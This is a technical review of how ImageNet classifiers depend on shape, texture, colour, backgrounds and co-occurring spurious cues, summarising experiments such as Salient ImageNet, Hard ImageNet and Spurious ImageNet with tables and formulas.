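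In Burgert and colleagues' test, the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed texture but only 28% after the fine shuffle. They conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. However, the shuffle was the more severe edit. By their measurements, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about half of the texture. The shuffle also adds artificial edges between the pieces. When they drew the edges of an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact pictures, relative accuracy fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the real shuffle. So the ranking of shape above texture depends partly on how severe each edit is.

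The greyscale result is easier to interpret because greyscale images contain no colour, and the networks still classified them fairly well. In a supporting experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at a time. Accuracy stayed highest when only shape remained and almost vanished when only colour remained. Networks can identify very little from colour alone, but they can still use it to distinguish objects of similar shape.

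Kihara and colleagues (2026) still describe CNNs as biased towards texture. They accept that a CNN's preference for one cue over a conflicting one does not prove that it relies on that cue, and they treat tests of preference and tests of reliance as complementary.

### Broad categories hide mistakes between similar classes

If a network mistakes a greyscale redbone for a vizsla, another reddish dog, it is wrong on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a test with 16 broad categories counts the answer as correct because both breeds are dogs. The 2017 and 2025 comparisons with people could not detect mistakes within a broad category, such as confusions among ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds.

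Losses are larger on all 1,000 classes. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 lost 16% of its correct answers in greyscale, about twice the 7.6% that the standard ResNet-50 lost on broad categories. The networks and their training differ, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference. But the 2025 study found a similar gap when smoothing removed texture. The standard ResNet-50 had a relative accuracy of 0.80 on the 16 categories, whereas the average over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 0.62.

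Colour also ranks third among the cues in that class-by-class analysis. The fine shuffle did more damage than greyscale in 94.2% of classes, and smoothing the texture did more damage in 77.6%. In 224 classes, however, removing colour was at least as harmful as smoothing the texture.

Burgert and colleagues name six examples of classes with unusually strong colour reliance: sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot, chain and tam-tam (a gong). None is a food, which is odd given the results for GoogLeNet and VGG16. One possible reason is noise, since each class has only 50 validation images. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a classifier has to guess between them. When accuracy is already low, a few changed guesses can change the ratio a lot.

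Singh and colleagues also tested networks on datasets in which all the classes are similar. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on each dataset in normal colours, then tested it on altered images.

| Collection | Normal colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 broad categories (STL-10) | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| 37 cat and dog breeds | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
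| 200 bird species | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |

In greyscale, the network kept more than 90% of its accuracy on the broad categories but only 40% on the birds. Without the earlier ImageNet training, it kept just 20% on the birds. Singh and colleagues note that the datasets with large drops in accuracy also tend to have more classes, so the number of classes could matter as well as their similarity.

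The flower result does not fit well with the 2025 study by Burgert and colleagues, who retrained an ImageNet network on the same flower collection but report only minor losses in greyscale across their everyday-photograph datasets. They used a larger network, ResNet-50, and a much smaller learning rate, which changes the original network less. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested them separately.

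### Missing colour and wrong colour

Swapping colour channels hurt performance more than converting images to greyscale in every row of Singh and colleagues' table. This is expected if the classifiers use colour as evidence. Greyscale removes the yellow that supports "school bus", while a swap replaces it with magenta, which may count as evidence for another class.

Some of the accuracy lost when colours are swapped may come from the strangeness of the pictures, since no photograph in ImageNet shows a green dog in front of purple grass. Minivans give a rough idea of how large this effect could be, because they come in many colours and their own colour should matter little. Of the 21 minivans VGG16 had classified correctly, it got 6 wrong after one swap and 1 wrong after the other. An effect of that size could explain much of the loss in a class where the number of correct answers fell by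 a quarter, but not the near-total loss for school buses.

Both tests also recolour the entire picture, so when a classifier fails on a swapped image of a goldfinch, the cause could be the bird's plumage or the leaves around it. For school buses, Wagner and colleagues produced explanations dominated by the yellow of the bus itself, but most classes have no such separate evidence. A cleaner test would recolour only the object, then only the background.

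Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the two tests measure different kinds of dependence. They trained a network on bird photographs with randomly altered colours and swapped channels, then on unaltered ones. It scored 71.5% in normal colours and 69.9% with swapped channels, but only 45.4% in greyscale. After this training, the particular colours of a bird barely affected the network's accuracy, but it still depended on the bird having some colour, presumably because colour differences mark out patches and stripes that are hard to see in grey.

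Kihara and colleagues used a third test, hue rotation, which moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel. Their ordinary ResNet-34 averaged 61.8% accuracy over ten rotations, almost the same as its 62.4% in greyscale. Accuracy dropped sharply only at some angles, so a single figure for accuracy with wrong colours depends a good deal on which colours the researcher picks.

### When colour is worth using

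People also rely on colour mainly for objects strongly associated with a particular colour. In a 1999 experiment by Tanaka and Presnell, which Singh and colleagues describe, people named objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in the wrong colours. The effect was clear for natural objects such as fruit and small for manufactured ones such as airplanes. VGG16 and GoogLeNet similarly depend on colour more for foods than for vehicles.

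The Tanaka and Presnell experiment also suggests why people seem to depend so little on colour in the studies that compare them with networks. Without colour, a person may take a fraction of a second longer but make no more errors. A classifier takes the same time over every picture, as Singh and colleagues point out, so any difficulty can only appear in its answers or its confidence. The relative accuracy of 0.999 for people in greyscale means that they did not need colour to tell dogs from chairs, though they may still have used it when it was available.

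There are no human results to compare with for the classes with the largest losses, because neither the 2017 nor the 2025 study asked people to name fruits, dishes or dog breeds in greyscale. This makes it hard to say how much of GoogLeNet's 60-point loss on fruit is excessive. Some loss is inevitable, because an orange and a grapefruit look alike in greyscale.

Training a network to rely less on colour can also make it less accurate on colour images. Kihara and colleagues trained a second ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had been given only recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness but not colour. The second network scored 64.6% in greyscale, 2.2 points better than the ordinary one, but only 69.7% in colour, 4.2 points worse. Some of that loss may be due to the imitated network's own poor accuracy, which was only 48%, rather than to relying less on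 colour. In medicine, colour can be part of the diagnosis. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images generally lost more in greyscale than those trained on everyday photographs, and they point to skin disease and tissue samples as fields where colour matters.

Relying on colour is partly justified for school buses. Yellow is the most obvious difference between an American school bus and other buses, and a person might also hesitate over a magenta one. But the same reliance becomes a fault in a country where school buses are white. The reliance is more clearly excessive for lifeboats and jack-o'-lanterns, which a person can recognise in a black-and-white photograph but GoogLeNet often could not.

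## How much of a prediction comes from the surroundings rather than the object?

A researcher can edit an angler or a bird feeder in a photograph without changing the fish or the bird. Several teams have edited ImageNet photographs by adding noise to a chosen region, pasting the object onto a different background, or deleting the object and keeping only its surroundings.

Editing the surroundings shows whether the classifier needs them to get the right answer, while deleting the object shows whether they can produce the label on their own. The two tests can give different answers for the same cue. In the invented hummingbird example, removing either the feeder or the bird leaves the label unchanged, so the feeder is enough to produce the label but isn't needed when the bird is present. If the bird and the feeder each added only 2 to the hummingbird score, against the rival label's 3, the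 classifier would miss a bird without a feeder but would not label a feeder alone "hummingbird".

### Noise on the fingers around a band-aid

Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet so that nobody would have to guess in advance which cues a classifier uses. They began with an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a network trained to resist small worst-case changes to an image, because a person can more easily see what its neural features respond to. For each class k, they scored every neural feature j by its average contribution to the class's logit:

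importance of feature j = w_kj × (average φ_j over training images that the network labels k)

They kept the five highest-scoring features per class. To limit the cost, they did this for 232 classes, chosen because various networks classified them especially well or especially badly.

Five crowd workers then judged whether each feature was core or spurious, and the majority vote decided the label. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to make it respond more strongly. Of the 1,160 features, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one of these. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), they judged all five features to be spurious.

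Singla and Feizi then extended these labels to more images. For each feature, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. They turned a map of the feature's response across each image into a soft mask m, with values near 1 where the response was strong and near 0 elsewhere. As a check, workers compared the images with the strongest and weakest responses among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the maps marked the same thing in both.

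The test itself adds random noise z to the image x, in proportion to the mask:

edited image = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. At the usual σ of 0.25, a person can still make out what the noisy region shows.

For the class "band aid", one spurious feature responded to fingers. Adding noise to the fingers lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.54 percentage points, or 27 fewer correct answers out of 65 images. The same calculation gives 30 fewer for space bars after noise on the surrounding keys, 21 fewer for plates after noise on the food, and 14 fewer for butterflies after noise on the flowers.

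These losses were measured on photographs chosen because they show the cue strongly, so they are weak evidence of how a classifier would treat a band-aid on a table. The photographs also came from the training set. A band-aid is usually on a finger, so a soft mask for fingers may also put some noise on the band-aid.

The class "drake" (a male duck) gives cleaner evidence because it allows a comparison between noise on the surroundings and noise on the duck. ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unedited images correctly. Noise on regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the duck, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The small drop for the duck regions suggests that noise alone does not explain the large drop for the surroundings. Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at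 least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. That criterion is generous, because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature in a class with the least damaging core one.

### The average shows no difference

Across all the classes, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions, at every noise level and for all four standard networks tested. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

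Neuhaus and colleagues draw a less alarming conclusion from the same result. Because the effect of the noise did not differ significantly between core and spurious features, they argue that it remains unclear whether the spurious ones are harmful, meaning that they can trigger the class without the object.

Neuhaus and colleagues are right that the experiment does not show harm in this sense, but a larger average loss for spurious regions would not have shown it either. The object is still in the picture when noise covers the fingers, so the test measures how much the classifier depends on the fingers, not how it would respond to fingers alone. They tested cues alone separately, using natural photographs without the object. Their objection does not affect the result for drakes, which is also about how much the classifier depends on a cue.

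The equal averages are hard to interpret. Classifiers may rely equally on objects and surroundings, but blurry masks that spill from one region into the other would also even out the losses. The images with core masks are also not the same set as those with spurious masks.

Neuhaus and colleagues also criticise how Singla and Feizi looked for cues. A ResNet-50 has only about two neural features per class, so one feature has to serve several classes, and some were labelled core for one class and spurious for another even though the images looked quite different. The five most important features of a class can also be near-duplicates. For "hummingbird", all five responded to similar groups of photographs, and none corresponded to the bird feeder. The list of 160 spurious features is therefore incomplete, even for the 232 classes.

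### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, replaced the whole background instead of corrupting part of it. They sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds, insects and fish, with 450 test images per group. They used a standard program to cut out the object in each image, then pasted it onto the background of a random image from either the same group or a randomly chosen group.

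The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy with same-group background − accuracy with random-group background

Both versions contain a pasted object with rough edges, so the subtraction should cancel most of the damage from editing. The table shows the results for three networks. ImageNet-9L contains all the ImageNet training images in the nine groups.

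| Test images | MobileNetV3, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-9L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.0% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-group background | 69.7% | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random-group background | 56.1% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 13.6 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background only | 15.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

All five ImageNet-trained networks in the study had gaps between 6 and 14 points, and the more accurate ones generally had smaller gaps. Given only a background, they did little better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40–50% on the same task, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that backgrounds carry a lot of information. An ordinary ImageNet classifier apparently leaves much of that information unused, at least when it sees only the background.

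The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same group, and another 6.0 when the backgrounds came from a random group. Rough edges and odd lighting must account for some of the 13.9 points, but some may come from a reliance on context that the background gap doesn't measure. For example, a hummingbird pasted onto a duck's lake counts as having a same-group background, because both are birds. A network that has learned 1,000 classes may link feeders to hummingbirds and lakes to ducks, so it could lose accuracy even when the background stays within the group.

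This might help explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet have smaller gaps than networks trained only on the nine groups, which Xiao and colleagues left as an open question. Their test supports this explanation only weakly, since training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad groups reduced the gap by 2.3 points.

The same study reports a larger figure that needs careful interpretation, that 35% of the images *require* their background. Xiao and colleagues counted an image this way if a network classified the original correctly but failed once the object was on a random background. They had trained that network on only about 45,000 images, and its accuracy was 86.0% on originals, 73.8% with same-group backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones. More than a third of the total drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the new background came from the same group. The 35% includes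 those failures, and it does not describe classifiers trained on all of ImageNet.

For 87.5% of objects, at least one background fooled the network into predicting the background's group. This is a worst-case figure, since each object was tried against a large collection of backgrounds. The most effective insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on 52% of the objects that were not insects, and most backgrounds fooled it far less often. In the unedited photographs, the background fooled the network in only about 3% of cases.

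### Deleting the object

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) trains and tests on a larger version of Salient ImageNet that covers nearly all of ImageNet. In 15 classes, the five most important features were all spurious. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studies these classes, which include ski, snorkel, dog sled, balance beam, hockey puck, howler monkey and swimming cap. Workers outlined the object in every image. For each of the 750 validation images, five workers outlined the object independently, and a majority vote decided whether each pixel belonged to it.

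Moayeri and colleagues used the outlines to remove the object in three ways: painting its pixels grey, painting the whole rectangle around it grey, or covering the rectangle with a copy of the neighbouring part of the picture. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and DeiT, a small vision transformer. DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 classes, still gave the original label to more than half of the images, whichever method they used. On 20 classes more typical of ImageNet, such as cars and dogs, the share was several times lower.

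They also gave each network a new final layer that chose only among the 15 classes:

| Edit | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object painted grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Rectangle painted grey | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Rectangle covered with neighbouring patch | 81.2% | 67.4% |

These scores are less surprising than they look, because with only 15 options, a snowy slope with a person on it leaves few plausible answers besides "ski" and "dog sled". Even with 1,000 options, a person who saw a skier with a grey box over the feet would probably guess that the box hid skis. Filling the area with a neighbouring patch is the better test, because it leaves no obvious sign that anything is missing. DeiT did about as well with the patch as with the grey rectangle, so its score can't be explained just by the rectangle showing that something was hidden.

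Some of the unedited photographs pose the same problem, because a standard program resizes each image and crops it to the central square before classification. In Hard ImageNet, this often removes much of the object and sometimes all of it. When the whole object is gone, a classifier that labels the image correctly must have used the surroundings, and the correct label still raises its benchmark score.

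### Comparing noise on the object with noise on the background

Hard ImageNet also uses a score that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, had introduced for the more typical classes. They add noise to the object alone, then to the background alone, and measure accuracy each time. The simple difference between the two accuracies is hard to compare across networks, because a network that noise hardly affects can't show a large difference. Their score, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), divides the difference by the largest value it could have had:

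RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, and the largest possible gap for that average is 60 points (100% and 40%), so RFS = 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

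On the typical classes, networks were on average more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. Adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest scores of any type, well below standard ResNets, so they depended relatively more on backgrounds. Singla and Feizi took Salient ImageNet's list of important features from a robust ResNet-50, which may give spurious features more weight than the standard classifiers that most people use. However, the noise tests then measured the effect on standard classifiers directly.

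On Hard ImageNet, scores were much lower and often negative. With the new final layer and noise of strength 0.25, DeiT scored −0.19 and ResNet-50 scored −0.18. But this noise has the same strength at every pixel, and the objects in Hard ImageNet are small, so the background received far more noise in total.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test with the total amount of noise held equal. This concentrates the noise on a small object, which favours the opposite result. Most scores were still lower than for the typical classes, but the retrained networks scored about the same on both collections at low noise. The finding that classifiers are more sensitive to the surroundings in these 15 classes generally holds, but any single negative score depends partly on how the researcher measures the amount of noise.

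### Small and off-centre objects

Objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and farther from the centre of the image than in typical ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this leads networks to rely on context. But the classes differ in other ways too. Howler monkeys, for example, are fairly large and central in their images, but the dense foliage around them may be easier to recognise.

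In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the size and position of objects while keeping the objects the same. Their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, covers all 1,000 classes. They cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole with an inpainting program, which generates a plausible continuation of the scene. They then pasted the object back as a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, in the centre or the top right corner of a 224-pixel image. The background was either the object's original one, with the hole filled, or a random one from another photograph. The losses in the table are the differences between results on the two backgrounds, in percentage points.

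| Network and object width | Centre: own → random background | Loss | Corner: own → random background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 56 pixels | 59.6% → 20.2% | 39.5 | 50.1% → 15.0% | 35.2 |
| ConvNeXt, 84 pixels | 74.4% → 50.8% | 23.6 | 70.1% → 46.5% | 23.6 |
| ConvNeXt, 112 pixels | 79.8% → 67.4% | 12.4 | 76.5% → 60.9% | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, 56 pixels | 45.8% → 11.8% | 34.0 | 36.7% → 6.8% | 30.0 |
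| ResNet-50, 84 pixels | 62.2% → 23.4% | 38.8 | 56.8% → 24.2% | 32.6 |
| ResNet-50, 112 pixels | 72.4% → 55.9% | 16.6 | 70.2% → 55.6% | 14.6 |

The object's size strongly affects how much the background matters. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, changing the background behind a central object lowered accuracy by 12 points at the largest object size and 39 at the smallest. BagNet's averaging formula suggests why. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, its patches make up a quarter of the average. If the object is 56 pixels across, they make up only a sixteenth, and the background supplies the rest. Ordinary networks combine information across the image in more complicated ways, but many also end with an average over positions.

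Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Their figures support the claim about position less clearly than the claim about size. Accuracy was usually lower when the object was in the corner, but this was true even on the object's own background, and switching to a random background often reduced accuracy no more in the corner than in the centre.

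Position mattered more when the background strongly suggested another class. A second version of the dataset had ten animals, mostly dogs, pasted onto backgrounds from ten classes that ConvNeXt could recognise without the object, such as snorkel, volleyball and bobsled. At the largest size, ConvNeXt's accuracy on the new backgrounds fell by 38 points for central animals (83.2% to 45.4%) and by 63 points for animals in the corner (79.8% to 17.0%).

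Some of these errors may not be faults. A photograph of a volleyball court with a tiny beagle pasted in one corner could reasonably have the label "volleyball", particularly if the inpainting left traces of the ball. Fatima and colleagues note that objects missed by ImageNet's bounding boxes stay in the background, along with other objects and clutter. The results for small objects therefore reflect both reliance on context and uncertainty about the picture's main subject.

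### What an edit changes besides the cue

All these methods produce images unlike those the classifier learned from. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs. With a random half of each image covered, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including crossword puzzle, maze and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least relevant parts of the image first, so a changed prediction was poor evidence that the covered part had mattered.

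Vision transformers avoid the problem because they can run with parts of the image missing. When Jain and colleagues deleted squares instead of blacking them out, the transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. Training a ResNet on images with missing squares also reduced the bias.

Singla and Feizi added noise instead of blacking out parts of the image because, they reasoned, if a network fails on a partly blacked-out picture, nobody can tell whether the missing cue or the black patch itself caused the failure. Noise leaves the content visible and also occurs in real camera images, though it can still cause errors in a network that has rarely been shown it.

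Unfamiliar patches mostly make a classifier more likely to be wrong. When a researcher edits the background, these extra errors add to the drop in accuracy and make reliance on context look greater than it is. But if the object is deleted instead, the patches make the classifier less likely to keep the original label, so reliance looks smaller than it is. Unfamiliar patches therefore probably don't explain why DeiT still correctly labels more than half of the Hard ImageNet pictures after their objects are removed.

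A better objection to deletion tests is that they can leave traces of the object. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask cut to the object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangle that hides the shape can also hide much of the scene. Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on the nine groups, classified 55.8% of images correctly when the object was a black silhouette, but only 34.0% when a black rectangle covered it. The difference suggests how much a silhouette can reveal, although some of it comes from the extra background that the rectangle hides. Even a rectangle reveals a little, since its size suggests the size of the object. A network trained on objects without any background scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, twice the rate of guessing.

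Inpainting removes the outline but can put the object back. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a program trained on photographs might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 inpainted photographs. Excluding those photographs lowered the measured reliance on context by about a sixth, from 0.274 to 0.228. The study also uses placebo edits, which repaint an object-sized patch of background, to measure how much editing alone changes a model's answers.

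The way a researcher cuts out the object can matter as much as the background. Fatima and colleagues repeated their experiment using outlines from an automatic program instead of rectangles. For ConvNeXt and large central objects, the loss from a random background rose from 12 points to 25. They attribute the increase to inaccurate outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects. The rectangles may also have understated the loss, since each one includes some of the original surroundings.

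A direct way to check for such damage is to cut the object out and paste it back where it came from. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this for ImageNet classifiers with photographs from another collection. The experiment combined eight kinds of animal and vehicle with eight backgrounds, such as sky, sea and building. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, then tested 20 others on new photographs. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct classifications on 800 images changed by more than eight when the objects were pasted back onto their own surroundings. Six of the 20 tested classifiers failed this check.

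The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with randomly assigned backgrounds and 43.7% with the hardest assignment. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of that 6.6-point drop. The classifiers used to choose the assignment were 51 points less accurate on airplanes in front of buildings than on the same airplanes against plain grey. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about two points. Familiar settings did not help either, as accuracy on airplanes was 4 points lower against clouds than against grey.

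## Can a co-occurring object alone produce the prediction?

A co-occurring object alone can produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for ordinary photographs that show a cue but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car, or eucalyptus leaves without a koala. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they collected 75 photographs that at least two of four classifiers labelled as the missing object. The photographs were unedited, so the mistakes cannot come from the image damage that complicates tests with noise and masks.

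It is much harder to tell how often classifiers make such mistakes, since the photographs were chosen for the collection partly because classifiers got them wrong.

### Two kinds of harm

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious feature can do harm. One is *spurious class extension*, in which the classifier assigns a class to images that show the spurious feature without the class object, so that "hummingbird" in effect covers both hummingbirds and feeders. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this, so users would probably notice only after deploying the classifier.

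A *spurious shared feature* is a cue that accompanies two classes but is more common in one of them. Fireboats and fountains both produce jets of water, but ImageNet has more training photographs of jets under "fireboat". As an invented example, suppose a jet adds 5 to the fireboat logit and 2 to the fountain logit, and a stone basin adds 2 to the fountain logit. A photograph of a fountain with both then scores 5 for fireboat and 4 for fountain, so the classifier labels it "fireboat". Unlike the mistake on the empty feeder, this one can lower accuracy on an ordinary test set, because the test set includes fountains.

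The same cue can cause both kinds of harm. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. Two of the published examples show bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers labelled both images "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

Those two are clearer mistakes than the empty feeders. ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders, so a classifier that must choose one of its 1,000 labels will always get an empty feeder wrong. It could still spread its probability over many classes, but in the ten published examples the robust network gave "hummingbird" a probability between 0.78 and 0.94.

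### Splitting the logit into components

To find the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the main ways in which photographs of the same class differ from one another in the network's last layers. They began by multiplying each neural feature by its weight for the class:

ψ_kj(x) = w_kj · φ_j(x)

The logit of class k is the sum of these weighted features plus the constant b_k. The weighting removes irrelevant variation. For example, a neural feature may vary a lot among hummingbird photographs, but if its weight for "hummingbird" is near zero, it hardly affects the hummingbird logit.

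They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising variation. For each class, they calculated the average ψ̄_k of the weighted features over its training images and subtracted it from each image's values. PCA finds the direction v_1 along which the remaining differences vary most, then the direction v_2 that varies most at right angles to v_1, and so on. Each direction can combine many neural features. Mathematically, the directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix

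C = Σ_s (ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)(ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)ᵀ

where s runs over the training images of the class. The contribution of component l to the logit is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k))

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average in direction v_l. The first converts that distance into logit points. Together the directions account for every difference from the average, so the logit splits exactly:

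f_k(x) = m_k + α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + α_D(x)

Here m_k is the average logit of the class over its own training images.

In the invented hummingbird example from earlier, the bird adds 6 to the hummingbird logit, the feeder adds 4, and the strongest rival class scores 3. Suppose every training photograph shows the bird equally clearly and a quarter of them include a feeder. The average logit is then 6 + 4/4 = 7.

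| Photograph | Average logit | Bird component | Feeder component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | 7 | 0 | +3 | 10 |
| Bird alone | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| Feeder alone | 7 | −6 | +3 | 4 |

The logits are the same as before, but the feeder's contribution now has its own column, measured from the class average.

### Thirteen hours of labelling

The network has 2,048 components for each class, far too many for a person to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues narrowed them down by generating a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variance. Starting from a plain grey image, a program changes the pixels, within a fixed budget, to make α_l as large as possible:

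picture = grey + δ, where δ maximises α_l(grey + δ) and the length of δ is at most 30

The starting grey image contains no objects, so anything recognisable in the generated picture reflects what the network has learned. The method only works with an adversarially robust network, because an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. For the hummingbird's feeder component, the generated picture shows a feeder and no bird. If the network also gives this picture a high probability of being a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce the label. For each class, the team kept the ten components whose pictures had the highest probability of belonging to that class.

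A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours, or about 45 seconds per class. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed any the two disagreed on, leaving 322 in 230 classes (one version of the paper gives 233).

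The second person reviewed only the components the first had marked, so this step could remove false alarms but not recover missed cues. Singla and Feizi had used looser criteria and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The two totals measure different quantities, because Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for cues strong enough to trigger a class alone.

### Building Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues next looked for real photographs of the cues in OpenImages, a collection of nine million images. They sorted the images by α_l, for example putting those with the strongest feeder component first. For their published examples, they checked the top 625 images that the robust network assigned to each class and kept those that did not show the class object but received the same label from three ordinary networks. This left between 77 images (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) per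 class. Many of the hummingbird images showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the team added feeder photographs from Flickr.

The larger dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has a looser rule under which only two of the four networks (the robust ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) had to give the wrong label. Two people also had to agree that each photograph showed the cue and not the object.

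Neuhaus and colleagues score a network on each class by comparing these 75 photographs with the 50 validation images of the real object. They use the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the share of the 3,750 possible pairs in which the image of the real object gets the higher class probability. A score of 1 means that this happens in every pair, and 0.5 is chance level. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes, and a higher score means less dependence on the cues.

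A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images. If a network gives every real quill a probability of 0.9 and every page of handwriting 0.6, its AUC is 1, yet it labels all the pages "quill". A ConvNeXt-L with an AUC of 0.93 for quills came close to this, labelling at least 71% of the handwriting photographs "quill". For ice-hockey pucks, Neuhaus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69, with every photograph without a puck labelled "puck".

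A network can also have a low AUC because it gives real objects low probabilities, even if it responds no more strongly to the cue. Accurate networks may therefore score higher partly because they recognise the objects better.

### Results across networks

The table shows some of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Networks marked "21k, then 1k" were trained on it first, then trained further (fine-tuned) on the usual 1,000 classes.

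| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 21k, then 1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
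| BEiT-L | 21k, then 1k | 88.6% | 0.921 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2 billion captioned web images, then 1k | 88.2% | 0.912 |

More accurate networks generally scored higher, with large exceptions. ResNet-101 was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 but scored 0.10 lower. Vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

Training on ImageNet-21k first helped more than any choice of architecture. It raised ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917 and ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910. This is probably because ImageNet-21k has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so it includes photographs of the cue under a different label, which ImageNet-1k lacks. Much larger web collections did no better. The highest score among networks with the usual 1,000 outputs was 0.924, for an EfficientNet-B5 also trained on a collection of 300 million images. Three larger EfficientNets trained the same way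 scored between 0.875 and 0.914.

Most networks lost some of the benefit when they returned to 1,000 classes. BEiTv2-L, for example, fell from 0.951 to 0.921, although the transformer Swin-B rose from 0.808 to 0.877. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a classifier with a "flag" label can assign probability to that label instead of to "flagpole".

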